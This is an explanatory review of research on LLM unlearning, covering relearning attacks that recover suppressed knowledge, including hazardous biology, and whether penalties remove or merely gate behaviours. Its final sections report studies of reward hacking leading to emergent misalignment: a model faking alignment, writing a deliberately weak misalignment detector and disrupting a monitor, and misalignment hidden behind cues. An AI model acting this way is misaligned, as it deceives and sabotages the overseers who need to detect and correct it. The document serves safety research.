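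Stopping unlearning early can keep a model from collapsing without making it resemble one that never saw the data. In *Is Gradient Ascent Really Necessary?*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested gradient ascent and negative preference optimization (NPO) on TOFU, a benchmark of questions about 200 invented authors. Llama2-7B scored about 0.63 on general ability both before and after unlearning. But on a measure of similarity to a model retrained without the forgotten authors, where the retrained model scores 1, gradient ascent scored 0.014 and NPO scored 0.007.

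### How much comes back

In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) measured relearning on MUSE-News, a benchmark built from news articles. They separately scored how closely a model's continuation of an article matched the real text and whether its answers to questions contained the right keywords. After unlearning, they retrained each model for 75 steps on a small part of the forget set.

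| Model | Article text, before retraining | Article text, after | Facts, before retraining | Facts, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 56.3 | – | 63.7 | – |
| Gradient ascent with a retain term | 22.5 | 73.2 | 53.4 | 57.1 |
| NPO | 0.3 | 41.5 | 41.3 | 50.1 |
| PARS | 0.9 | 26.8 | 40.1 | 45.3 |

PARS, the researchers' own method, also trains against classifiers designed to read the forgotten text from the model's internal activity. Under NPO, the article text almost disappeared from the output and then largely returned. The facts had never disappeared to nearly the same extent.

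However, these scores measure more than recovery. The model unlearned by gradient ascent ended at 73.2, well above the original's 56.3, so retraining must have taught it something new. The retraining texts were also part of the test set, and the comparison lacks a model that had never seen the articles. In Kaleem's experiment with invented people, which did include such a model, NPO left only a modest advantage in relearning.

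A better design tests the model on facts that the retraining data leaves out. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) uses a protocol from Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger in which a model unlearns a set of facts, is retrained on 80% of them, and then answers questions about the other 20%. If the facts are independent, retraining on some of them cannot teach the model the rest.

Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, went further and retrained models on facts they had never been asked to forget. They first taught Llama-2-7b-chat about all 200 TOFU authors and then made it unlearn ten of them. The test gave an author's place and date of birth and asked for the full name. Before the test, the researchers retrained the model on one of two sets of questions:

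- other questions about the forgotten authors, such as where a named author was born
- questions asking for the full names of different authors

Training on questions about different authors restored more of the forgotten names than training on other questions about the forgotten authors, whether the researchers had used gradient ascent, NPO or a third method for unlearning. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, the questions about different authors restored names within a few updates, while the other questions about the forgotten authors restored none, even though these questions mention the author by name.

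A model could hardly work out an invented person's exact name from other people's names, so the names must have survived in the weights. The test covered only ten authors, but it is much stronger evidence of gating than a score that rises after retraining on the forgotten text itself.

Yoon and colleagues attribute the result to the form of the questions. The forgotten questions all asked for a name in similar words, so the penalty seems to have suppressed answers to that kind of question, and practice with the same kind of question weakened the suppression. When the researchers paraphrased the questions in varied ways before unlearning, less of the forgotten information came back and the model lost less of its general ability. This suggests that penalizing a model's own varied answers might also suppress a behavior more thoroughly than penalizing one fixed wording.

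### Recovery from a general collapse

A score can also rise because retraining repaired a broken model. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) includes relearning tests on WMDP, a benchmark of four-option multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The score is the share of questions answered correctly, so a model that guesses gets about 25%.

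After gradient ascent on Zephyr-7B, retraining raised accuracy on the hazardous questions by 16.5 percentage points. It also raised accuracy on general questions, from 26.3% to 54.5%. Gradient ascent had left the model close to guessing on every subject, so much of the recovery was not specific to hazardous knowledge.

The retraining probably did not teach the model that much general knowledge either. Most of it must have survived the collapse without reaching the output, which is an unwanted form of gating. Another method, RMU, pushes the model's internal representation of the forget text toward a random vector. It reduced accuracy on the hazardous questions almost to chance, but retraining restored 27.8 points. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* reports that the methods that looked best before retraining showed the largest recovery afterward.

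Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, classify such outcomes by two questions. Forgetting is catastrophic if the model also loses knowledge it was supposed to keep. It is reversible if brief retraining restores nearly all of the original performance on the forget set. This gives four regimes:

| Regime | Knowledge the model should keep | Forgotten knowledge after retraining |
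|---|---|---|
| Reversible, non-catastrophic | mostly intact | returns |
| Reversible, catastrophic | collapses, then returns | returns |
| Irreversible, catastrophic | collapses for good | stays lost |
| Irreversible, non-catastrophic | intact | stays lost |

Unlearning aims for the last regime, but after a single unlearning request, the researchers' models usually ended up in the first. For instance, the open model Yi-6B originally had 78.9% accuracy on the forget set of scientific abstracts and computer code. All six methods lowered it, but one pass of retraining often restored most of the lost accuracy. With two of the methods, one of them a form of gradient ascent, accuracy returned to about 77%.

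Repeated requests caused more damage. With moderate settings, gradient ascent made performance collapse on both kinds of knowledge, and retraining restored both. In other runs, neither returned. Only one case looked like lasting, targeted forgetting, which the paper calls "seemingly irreversible".

They explain reversible collapse as the result of small changes near the logits, which can ruin a model's answers while leaving its earlier features intact. In the collapsed models, changing the prompt or adding worked examples did not bring the knowledge back, but retraining did. A test that only changes the context would therefore have missed the surviving knowledge.

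The four regimes do not correspond exactly to removal and gating. Xu and colleagues compare each retrained model with the original, not with one that never saw the forget set. Retraining on the forget set can restore a high score by teaching the material again, particularly if much of the text is easy to predict. A model may also fail to recover because unlearning damaged its general ability to learn, even if some of the old knowledge remains.

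### Forget data as a signal

A model that has forgotten some material should treat it like material it has never seen. Ren and colleagues describe an experiment that tested this on three groups of TOFU questions: those the model had unlearned, those it was supposed to remember, and similar ones it had never seen. After gradient ascent, the model's internal representations of the remembered and never-seen questions stayed close together, but those of the unlearned questions moved far away.

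The model could therefore still recognize the forget data, and had learned to treat it as a signal to withhold an answer. The separation tended to be clearer when unlearning worked better. When the researchers combined an unlearned question with an ordinary one, the representation moved toward the unlearned group and the model got worse at answering the ordinary question. A gate that opens and closes depending on the input would be expected to have this effect.

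Gradient ascent rewards high error on the data to be forgotten. A model can produce that error by recognizing the data, without removing what it learned from it. Ren and colleagues report that after gradient ascent, a model may fail a full question but answer correctly when given only part of the question.

### Output suppression and erasure

Reisizadeh and colleagues proved that a model can retain information that does not appear in its output. They divide a model into a backbone, which computes the final hidden state, and a decoder, which turns that state into logits. In the earlier example, a hidden unit added equally to the logits of Paris, London and Rome, so changing its activity leaves their probabilities the same. A backbone could encode information in that activity without affecting the model's answers.

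The theorem extends this to any direction in the hidden state. Let ε be the most that one unit of movement along the direction changes any logit, after subtracting a constant shared by all of them. Under assumptions about the noise in the hidden state,

information about the secret in the output ≤ ε² × (variance of the secret's signal)

information in the hidden state ≥ ½ × log(1 + signal power / noise variance)

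The decoder determines ε, while the second line depends only on the backbone. If ε is zero, the output carries no information along that direction, however much the hidden state contains. The theorem shows that a model can suppress information without erasing it, but not that training on a penalty causes this.

To test real models, Reisizadeh and colleagues trained a new decoder for each layer on 80% of the forget questions and tested it on the rest. When asked what year a television presenter had hosted Elton John's stag party, the model answered 2004 after NPO, while a decoder reading layer 28 gave the correct year, 2005. On all three benchmarks, the new decoders recovered substantial information missing from the models' own answers.

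These results suggest that suppression happens late in the network, but not necessarily in the decoder, because the model's three layers after layer 28 are part of the backbone under the theorem's definition.

Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, also found that unlearning mainly changed the later layers. They taught Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma2-9B facts about TOFU authors in five languages, then trained the models to forget two of those authors, mostly by using DPO to make them prefer "I don't know" over the true answer. The early layers, which represent meaning in much the same way across languages, stayed largely intact.

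The researchers then computed a single direction from the difference between a model's internal states before and after unlearning. Shifting the unlearned model's internal states along that direction recovered 50% of the lost knowledge in Qwen and 90% in Gemma, without any retraining. One direction could hardly contain the answers to dozens of questions, so most of the recovered knowledge must still have been in the weights. But DPO also trains a model toward a replacement answer, so this is less direct evidence about the effect of a pure penalty.

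### What probes and restoration can miss

*Probe-Geometry Alignment*, in which one training step brought back a suppressed secret, also offers evidence from probes, but this evidence is weaker than it first appears. The researchers trained a four-layer network to recall one secret sentence and found that one of its 32 attention heads was responsible. Editing that head changed 0.76% of the weights and cut the probability of the sentence from 1 to about 0.0001, yet a probe could still identify it perfectly. The probe was just as accurate after each of five published unlearning methods.

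However, gradient ascent was the only one of the five methods that failed to suppress the sentence, so the perfect probe result in that case is little evidence about penalties. The probe may also detect something other than the mechanism that produces the text. When the researchers deleted the direction that the probe used at one layer of Pythia-70M, the probe's signal there largely disappeared, but the model kept reciting its memorized passages. A probe that still works after unlearning therefore shows that the model represents the memorized text differently from other text, but not that the model can still recite it.

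Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Suppression or Deletion*, tried to restore the lost ability instead of just reading it. They made image classifiers forget one class, such as birds, using 12 methods. They then identified features specific to that class in the original model and used them to change the corresponding features in the unlearned one:

new value = unlearned value + 10 × (original value − unlearned value)

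If the model recognized birds again, the researchers concluded that unlearning had only suppressed the class. After unlearning with a method based on gradient ascent, accuracy on birds recovered from 0% to 100% at all three layers they tested. Accuracy also recovered substantially with most of the other methods, but it stayed at 0% with a method that resets layers, which the researchers interpret as deletion.

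One control makes this conclusion doubtful. Jang and colleagues also retrained a classifier without any bird pictures, starting from a network pretrained on a large general collection of images. It too went from 0% to between 96 and 100%, which they attribute to features left over from pretraining. If they are right, the test cannot distinguish a class that a model learned and then suppressed from one that it could recognize from its general knowledge.

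The procedure also supplies values from the original model and amplifies them tenfold, so it shows only that later layers can still respond to those features. The unlearned model may no longer compute them. Resetting layers could block the response even if earlier layers kept the features. Ren and colleagues describe a similar problem with tests that optimize a model's input directly, because these tests can make a model produce text it has never seen.

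### When one step of ascent is enough

Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2025), in *Provable Unlearning with Gradient Ascent on Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, proved that a single step of ascent can unlearn an example. Their argument is easiest to follow for a linear classifier, which scores an input by multiplying it by a list of weights. After long training, these weights are approximately a sum of the training examples:

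weights ≈ c₁ × example 1 + c₂ × example 2 + ...

where each coefficient also carries the sign of the example's label. An ascent step on one example subtracts a multiple of that example. If the step has the right size, it cancels exactly that example's term and leaves the others in place.

The result is close to what retraining without the example would produce if the examples barely overlap. Melamed and colleagues extended the proof to networks with one hidden layer and to forgetting several examples at once. They also proved that, for one artificial data distribution, the unlearned network still classifies new examples well.

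Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion in *Ascent Fails to Forget* for correlated forget and retain sets. A case with two examples shows how both results can be true. Each example has length 1 and the same label, and training gives both a score of 1. Ascent then continues until the forgotten example scores zero.

| Overlap between examples | Model | Score of kept example | Score of forgotten example |
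|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Retrained without the forgotten example | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | After ascent | 1 | 0 |
| 0.8 | Retrained without the forgotten example | 1 | 0.8 |
| 0.8 | After ascent | 0.2 | 0 |

When the forgotten and kept examples don't overlap, gradient ascent matches retraining. With an overlap of 0.8, a model trained only on the kept example still classifies the forgotten one correctly, so the forgotten example's score shouldn't be reduced to zero. Doing so also nearly eliminates the kept example's score. A smaller step of 0.56 would leave scores of 0.56 for the kept example and 0.44 for the forgotten one, the same proportion as after retraining. The step's size therefore matters as much as its direction, and in practice nobody knows the right size without retraining.

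Mavrothalassitis and colleagues make the same point about forget sets chosen at random. A model retrained without such a set should be as accurate on it as on any new data. For a set of 1,000 examples, their bound gives at most a 1.4% chance that the two accuracies differ by five percentage points or more. If the model is right on 90% of new data, successful unlearning should leave it right on about 90% of the forget set, but gradient ascent keeps lowering its accuracy there.

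In logistic regression with correlated data, combining ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set can produce a model farther from the retrained model than the original was. For some forget set sizes, stopping early does not help. In image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, most runs either changed the model little or broke it. Some runs appeared to make the model forget ten random pictures, but finding those runs required choosing the learning rate and stopping point after seeing the results.

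The condition in Melamed and colleagues' proof is very strict. For ten examples and a network with 100 hidden units, it allows an overlap of at most 0.0000025, while two random directions in 1,000 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.03. Sentences share words, grammar and subject matter, so language data is much closer to the correlated case. Ren and colleagues note that no theory yet guarantees that ascent removes anything from a large language model.

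The same condition suggests that a penalty could remove a behavior whose features nothing else uses, as in the no-overlap example, where a hidden unit supported only Paris. Following a planted hint, however, depends on reading and understanding the prompt, abilities the model also needs to answer honestly. Strong penalties on such a behavior would tend either to damage those abilities, as gradient ascent did in He and colleagues' experiment with Qwen3-4B, or to leave them in place and block their effect on the answer.

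## What genuine removal looks like in a network

Few unlearning experiments include a control, a comparable network that never had the behavior. Without one, a large recovery after retraining can be mistaken for evidence of gating. *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026) reports tests on image classifiers trained from scratch without one class of pictures. Across ten choices of the missing class, every classifier started at 0% accuracy on it. One relearning procedure raised this to between 39% and 86%, and another to between 4% and 54%. These classifiers had no suppressed knowledge to recover, so an unlearned network's score of 80% after retraining is not evidence of gating unless the control scores much lower.

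*UNO* (2025) retrained image generators on 20 examples of what they had unlearned. With handwritten digits, every unlearned model produced the forgotten digit less often than a control that had never seen it before. With photographs of faces, every unlearned model recovered more than the control did, which suggests that some of what it had learned survived. The digit result goes beyond removal, because a model that learns more slowly than one new to the material probably has some damage or inhibition that interferes with relearning.

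### Copying a model that never learned

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested the best suppression they could construct. Their experiment, called oracle matching, had four steps:

1. They trained a base model on English and Korean text, and an "oracle" of the same design on English alone.
2. They trained the base model to copy the oracle's output probabilities on text in both languages, until the two were nearly identical.
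3. They trained a third model, which started from random weights, to copy the oracle in the same way.
4. They taught all three Korean and compared how fast they learned.

These models had about 100 million parameters. The researchers repeated the experiment on arithmetic with 300-million-parameter models. The base model learned all four operations, and the oracle learned only addition and subtraction.

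Oracle matching trains a base model to produce almost the same probabilities as an oracle, a model that really lacks the ability. This avoids both the incomplete forgetting and the overshoot of ordinary unlearning. The base model still regained Korean, or multiplication and division, rapidly, while the oracle and a model trained to match it from random weights learned slowly, at about the same rate. The two matched models had the same target outputs but different starting weights, so the base model's speed must have come from what its starting weights already contained. The base model had also had more training in total, which may explain part of its lead.

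The softmax gradient helps explain why copying did not go deeper. When a model learns to match another model's probabilities, each step changes the logit of option v by

step × (oracle's probability of v − model's probability of v)

Once the probabilities match, this is zero for every option, so earlier layers receive no gradient either. Training then stops changing the network, apart from side effects such as weight decay, whatever the network's features still encode.

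The relearning test was demanding. It ran for 500 steps at each of ten learning rates, and the researchers kept the best result at every checkpoint. They report in a post of the same title on the forum LessWrong that even the arithmetic oracle reached 50% on the operations it had never learned.

### Distilling into fresh weights

Distillation trains one model to reproduce another's output probabilities. Lee, Foote and colleagues used it to separate a model's behavior from its weights. They first made the base model unlearn Korean or the two arithmetic operations, then distilled the result into a student model that started with random weights, using the original training data.

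They tried three unlearning methods. One combined a penalty on Korean with ordinary training on English. Within 100 steps, it raised the model's loss on Korean from 3.5 to over 30 nats per token, while the loss on English rose by less than 0.15. Another trained the model to be as uncertain as possible about the unwanted material. It cut accuracy on multiplication and division from 87% to about 1%, and on addition and subtraction from 88% to 80%.

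The unlearned models quickly recovered the suppressed abilities when retrained. The distilled students were more resistant, and some came close to a model trained from scratch on data filtered to exclude all Korean, multiplication or division. The weakest result came from RMU on arithmetic. RMU had suppressed the operations poorly to begin with, and its student relearned them quickly.

That failure shows the limit of the method. A student can learn anything its teacher's probabilities reveal, even if the teacher never outputs it. In the LessWrong post, the researchers describe a small model that unlearned how to tell stories involving trees. Its student still relearned the skill easily, which they say would not have happened with filtered data. In the comments, one of them suggests how such leaks can occur. A teacher might have learned which two cities house a company's data centers, where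 the location of the first is secret. Given a harmless sentence about the second, the teacher may assign both cities a high probability, and the student learns both.

### Damaging the weights first

Replacing all the weights means rebuilding everything else the model knew. Lee, Foote and colleagues therefore developed UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs), which starts the student from a damaged copy of the unlearned model:

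damaged weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + α × β × random weights

The constant α sets how much of the old network to discard, and β sets the size of the noise. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, each weight shrinks to 40% of its value and gains a little noise. The undamaged unlearned model then serves as the teacher until the student regains at least 95% of its performance on the material to be kept.

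Robustness was measured on a scale from 0, for plain unlearning, to 1, for training on filtered data. For example, if retraining brought an unlearned model to 80% on the unwanted task, a model trained on filtered data to 50%, and an UNDO model to 65%, the UNDO model's robustness would be 0.5.

More damage gave more robustness but took more computation to repair. For Korean, the relationship was roughly linear. At the strongest setting, UNDO matched training on filtered data while using 60 to 80% as much computation. Only the unlearning step needs labeled examples, so just 0.01% of the training data had to be labeled. However, UNDO starts from a fully trained model, and the reported figure does not include the computation needed to train it.

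Most of the benefit seems to come from the retraining rather than the noise. The value of β made little difference, and a later experiment used β = 0, so the damage consisted only of shrinking every weight by the same factor. Shrinking alone erases no information, since multiplying the weights back up would restore the original network. But it forces the student to rebuild its abilities, and the teacher's outputs guide it to rebuild only some of them. Weight decay similarly sped up the loss of unused representations in the grammar experiments.

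UNDO worked less well on Gemma-2-2B, an open model from Google with about 2 billion parameters. The researchers tried to remove hazardous knowledge of biology and cybersecurity, and used MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, to check what else the model lost.

| α | MMLU score after distillation |
|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | 55% |
| 0.25 | 49% |
| 0.35 | 37% |
| 0.6 | 25% |

A score of 25% on MMLU is no better than guessing, so the setting that worked in the small models wiped out the abilities the test measures. At α = 0.25, UNDO slowed relearning, but other methods offered a similar trade-off between robustness and general ability. The researchers attribute these results to too little retraining, which is plausible but untested. They distilled on 300 million tokens, or 0.015% of the amount originally used to train Gemma, whereas the small models had needed 20 to 35% of their original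 data at α = 0.6.

A commenter on the post called the results underwhelming because reaching a robustness of 0.5 took about 30% of the compute of full training. The researchers replied that the exact percentages may not carry over to other settings. They were surprised that distillation had taken about as much compute as training from scratch, and they suspect they had undertrained the original models.

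### Filtered training data as a benchmark

The control in these experiments is a model whose training data never included the unwanted material. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built such models at a larger scale in *Deep Ignorance*. They removed documents related to biological threats, then trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens each. Their stronger filter discarded any document with at least two blocklisted terms, which removed about 8% of the main training set. The filtered models did as well as an unfiltered one on unrelated subjects.

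The researchers then fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had filtered out. The filtered models resisted relearning for the full 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models protected by methods applied after training. But the fine-tuning text amounted to only about 0.06% of the original training data, and more of it might well have taught the models the subject.

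Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the standard multiple-choice test for this knowledge, so the researchers used versions that made such shortcuts less useful.

A further test trained the models on ordinary Wikipedia text. This left the filtered models' scores unchanged, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that trains a model to divert its internal activity when it reads harmful text. Unrelated articles could hardly have taught the model the missing biology, so circuit breaking must have gated the knowledge rather than removed it.

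The filtered models lacked the facts but still answered well when the researchers gave them a passage containing the answer. Circuit breaking blocked these answers, so in this case gating prevented answers that removing the knowledge did not.

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) compares unlearned and never-taught models using the same measure. The researchers trained 254-million-parameter models on Wikipedia and tried several ways of excluding biology. Their own method, SGTM, reserves a small part of the network for biology during training. Text labeled as biology can change only that part, which the researchers set to zero at the end. They then measured how much biology text each model needed to catch up with a model trained on everything.

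| Model | Biology text needed | Share of the strict filter's figure |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on everything, then unlearned with RMU | 13 million tokens | 14% |
| Trained without biology articles | 85 million | 92% |
| Trained without biology, medicine, chemistry or environment articles | 92 million | 100% |
| SGTM | 92 million | 100% |

By the definition used here, RMU mostly gated the knowledge, while SGTM came close to removing it. Because SGTM slightly weakened the model in general, the researchers also compared it with a model trained without biology articles and stopped early, at the same level of general ability. The two performed about the same in the later stages of relearning, so general damage may account for SGTM's small lead in the table.

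Models trained on filtered data can still learn something about the excluded subject, because relevant passages appear in other documents. Rathi and Radford (2026, *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*) tried to keep medical knowledge out of models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. Their largest model predicted medical text as well as an unfiltered model trained with about a thirtieth of the computing power when they removed whole documents, and one seven-thousandth when they removed individual tokens. A control trained on loosely filtered documents may therefore relearn the subject fast enough to make an unlearned model look better than it is.

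### Measuring the delay

Relearning speed can be summarized in a single number. Tran and Woo (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, propose

delay = sum over relearning steps of (error at that step − error when relearning is complete)

A model that relearns quickly has a small total. Earlier studies often timed relearning in seconds, which depends on the hardware and shows little about the course of learning. The new measure has a weakness, however, because it also counts how far the model was pushed down beforehand. In this invented example, the entries are the remaining excess error at each step:

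| Model | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never learned | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 15 |
| Mildly suppressed | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Strongly suppressed | 20 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 22 |

The strongly suppressed model recovers completely in two steps but has the longest delay. A penalty can easily suppress a model this strongly, as when the loss on Korean rose above 30 nats. Measuring error as the share of wrong answers reduces the problem, since that share cannot exceed 100%.

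Tran and Woo's theory has the same feature. If every relearning step removes at least a fraction 1/κ of the remaining excess error, the total delay is at most

κ × excess error at the start

The condition number κ describes how unevenly the loss curves in different directions. The unlearning method tries to raise both factors, using gradient ascent to increase the starting error, and using noise and weight decay to make relearning harder. The proof assumes a convex loss, shaped like a single bowl, but the loss of a deep network is not convex.

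The target should therefore be the delay of a matched model that never learned the material, rather than the longest possible delay. Ideally, both models should start from the same error, as in oracle matching.

### Why the starting weights matter

Penalizing a behavior and training a model to copy an oracle without the ability both start from weights that already support the behavior, and both use a training signal that depends only on the model's outputs. If a near-perfect match to the oracle leaves most of the underlying machinery in place, a low rate of bad behavior after reinforcement learning is weak evidence that the machinery is gone. A student trained from fresh weights starts without this machinery and develops it only if the teacher's outputs convey it.

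*Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, a later personal essay by the paper's lead author, makes the stronger claim that no method that takes little compute will robustly remove an ability after training, because networks do not store abilities in separable pieces. On this view, removal requires enough damage to the weights, but such damage does not guarantee it. The essay also cites research on "subliminal learning", in which a teacher model passed hidden traits to a student model through seemingly unrelated data, but only if both had started from the same weights.

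The experiments support this conclusion better for broad abilities than for narrow ones. Korean and multiplication probably draw on much of a small network, whereas a single fact may depend on only a few components. In the discussion of the LessWrong post, the researchers suggest that adding noise to just those components might remove a fact much more efficiently. SGTM shows that an ability can be confined to a small part of a network, but developers must decide before training what they may later want to remove. That is difficult for a behavior like following planted hints, which developers may discover only after training.

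## Tests of suppressed behavior in new situations

Developers usually check whether training has stopped a behavior by using prompts much like those in the training data. A behavior that is only gated may return on other kinds of prompts, as in renewal. But a behavior may also return because the training never affected it in the new situation. Tests in new situations therefore measure how far suppression spreads and give only indirect evidence about what happened inside the network.

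### Safety training that used only chat

The best-known case comes from *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a November 2025 paper by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic. Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing the task, for example by making a program's tests pass without writing code that works. The researchers told a pretrained model about ways to cheat, either in its prompt or through extra training documents, then trained it with reinforcement learning on some of Anthropic's real coding environments.

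*Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment*, by the blogger thezvi, describes a model that began to misbehave in other ways at exactly the point in training when it learned to cheat. It cooperated with malicious users, considered harmful goals and pretended to be aligned. When the researchers asked it to work on the code for their own project, it wrote a deliberately weak tool for detecting its misalignment. Researchers call this spread from one narrow bad behavior to broad misconduct "emergent misalignment".

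MacDiarmid and colleagues then gave the model safety training based on human feedback, using ordinary chat prompts. Misalignment on chat-like tests fell to zero. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that up to 70% of the earlier misalignment remained on agentic tests, in which the model carries out a task with software tools. The model also kept sabotaging the research code.

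The paper's abstract lists more varied safety training as one of three effective remedies, but doesn't say how much it reduced misalignment. The other two were preventing the cheating and "inoculation prompting", which tells the model during training that cheating is acceptable. Inoculation prompting reduced misalignment by 75 to 90%, even though the model still learned to cheat.

Safety training of this kind includes negative updates but also makes good responses more likely, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of a penalty. The model clearly kept some ability and tendency to misbehave despite scoring zero in chat, since the same weights produced the misconduct in agentic tasks. It is less clear that a gate was holding back one shared mechanism. The model may have had partly separate tendencies for chat and for agentic work, and the training may have removed only the first.

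### How often cheating spreads

Two groups have since tried to produce the same kind of misalignment in open models and got weaker results. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) describe a partial replication at the UK AI Security Institute. They trained two sizes each of Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS on programming problems they had made vulnerable to three specific cheats. In one version, the prompt described the cheats and told the model not to use them. In the other, the model first trained on about 70,000 synthetic documents that described the cheats.

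The models learned to cheat in most settings, but misalignment was inconsistent. The table shows some of the most misaligned models. The average covers six tests, one of which measured whether the model would frame a colleague.

| Model | Source of knowledge about cheats | Average misalignment | Framed a colleague |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B | prompt | 4.0% | 18% |
| Olmo 32B | prompt | 6.4% | 27% |
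| GPT-OSS 20B | prompt | 4.1% | 4% |
| Olmo 7B, two runs | documents | 12.8% and 10.0% | 65% and 39% |
| Olmo 32B, two runs | documents | 6.3% and 5.7% | 25% and 15% |

The test about framing a colleague accounts for 84% of the highest average. Part of the misalignment may also have come from training on documents about cheating rather than from cheating during reinforcement learning. In Olmo 32B and GPT-OSS 120B, the documents raised the average before any reinforcement learning, which did not happen in Anthropic's experiment.

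Yudelson and Ivanov, in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, left out the documents and the hints. They trained GPT-OSS 120B and Kimi K2.5, an open Chinese model, on a more varied set of coding environments and let the models discover cheats for themselves. Both learned to cheat reliably and also cheated more in environments they had never seen. But they scored about zero on the same six misalignment tests, except that Kimi sometimes disrupted a monitor, as it had before training.

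Even the cheating spread unevenly. The models did well at exploiting environments similar to those in training, but elsewhere they often tried one trick and stopped. Yudelson and Ivanov think the models learned a toolkit of tricks instead of a general drive for reward. They suggest that documents about reward hacking may lead a model to treat it as a single trait of a malicious character. They also acknowledge that their training may have been too weak or too focused on software. The models were probably not immune to broad misalignment, since both developed it after supervised training on bad examples.

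They also tried to suppress cheating midway through training by adding a prompt that told the model cheating was terrible and it must never do it. Cheating dropped for a while, then rose again because the training still rewarded it.

These studies make it doubtful that cheating usually leads to broad misalignment. They provide little evidence on whether safety training in chat carries over to agentic tasks, because their main experiments produce cheating models without then giving them safety training. The evidence on that question still comes mainly from Anthropic's own model.

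### Remedies that leave misalignment tied to cues

Dubiński and colleagues tested three common remedies for emergent misalignment: mixing good examples into the bad data, training on good examples afterward, and inoculation prompting. To check whether misalignment returned when a question resembled the bad training data, they asked eight general questions, such as how to make a quick buck, with and without a cue. Misaligned answers included harmful advice and extreme opinions that had not appeared in the training data.

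| Training | Cue | Misaligned without cue | Misaligned with cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% poisonous fish recipes and 80% harmless recipes | a fishing trip instead of a road trip, in one question | 0% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code and 80% helpful chat | instruction to answer as a Python string | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4.1, same mixture | same | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code and then 10,000 helpful chat examples | same | near 0% | 0.41% |
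| GPT-4.1, insecure code that users requested for teaching | a request for class materials | near 0% | 7.1% |

Mixing and later training add good examples, and inoculation changes the instructions that accompany the bad ones, so none of these remedies is a penalty. All the training was supervised. In the mixtures, the model also had no earlier behavior to suppress, because it saw good and bad examples together and learned from the start when to produce each kind.

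Training on good examples afterward comes closest to suppressing an established behavior, and it left a very small effect. Three trained models each answered eight questions 100 times, and about ten of the 2,400 answers were misaligned (0.41%). That was about ten times the rate without the cue, and the original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers, so some misalignment probably survived. But this is much weaker evidence of a hidden tendency than the 22.3% from the mixture.

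Some of the dependence on cues also existed before any remedy was applied. After GPT-4o was trained only on insecure code, its rate of misaligned answers rose from 20% to 65% when prompts resembled a coding task. Dubiński and colleagues therefore divide the effect of the bad data into a general tendency and one that depends on context, and they think the remedies mainly reduce the general one.

The cue that brings back a suppressed behavior can be hard to guess, as experiments with inoculation prompting show. Researchers trained GPT-4.1 on a dataset that teaches it to answer as Adolf Hitler when a question has a particular format. Without inoculation, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time in that format. The researchers also trained models on the same data with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. Most of these models rarely or never claimed to be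 Hitler without a system prompt, but with the training instruction the rate was close to 100%. An instruction never to adopt unexpected characters also brought the persona back in many answers, so the models seem to have responded more to the instruction's wording than to its meaning. After training with a different inoculation instruction, a much narrower range of prompts brought the persona back, so this range can depend on details that developers would not expect to matter.

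Training a model on its own answers, as reinforcement learning does, reduced misalignment but did not eliminate it. GPT-4.1 learned to give obviously false answers to trivia questions when instructed to. Under the same instruction, 11.6% of its answers to the eight general questions were misaligned after training on its own false answers, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's. Including written reasoning in the training data also lowered the rate. For DeepSeek-V3.1, it was 18.4% in an earlier experiment without reasoning and 3.1% with full reasoning, although the same kind of data with the reasoning removed also lowered it, to 6.3%. These differences may help explain why inoculation worked better in Anthropic's reinforcement learning than in supervised training.

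### How contrast creates a gate

Good examples can fail to remove a bad tendency and also teach the model when to show it, as Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning*. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on examples of reward hacking, each with an inoculation prompt that made passing the grading script the only goal. They then replaced most of these examples with the model's own ordinary answers to similar tasks under a normal assistant prompt, keeping the total at 970 examples.

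| Training data | Misaligned under the inoculation prompt |
|---|---|
| none | 4.3% |
| reward hacking only | 6.7% |
| 20% reward hacking, 80% clean answers to similar tasks | 15.7% |
| 20% reward hacking, 80% general instructions | 9.7% |
| 20% reward hacking, 80% math word problems | 6.0% |

The mixture that produced a misalignment rate of 15.7% contained only a fifth as many bad examples as the data that produced 6.7%. Under the normal assistant prompt, the rate stayed at 4.5%, so a test without the cue would have shown nothing unusual. The rates somewhat overstate the effect because they come from the point in each run where misalignment was highest, but the researchers used that point for every mixture.

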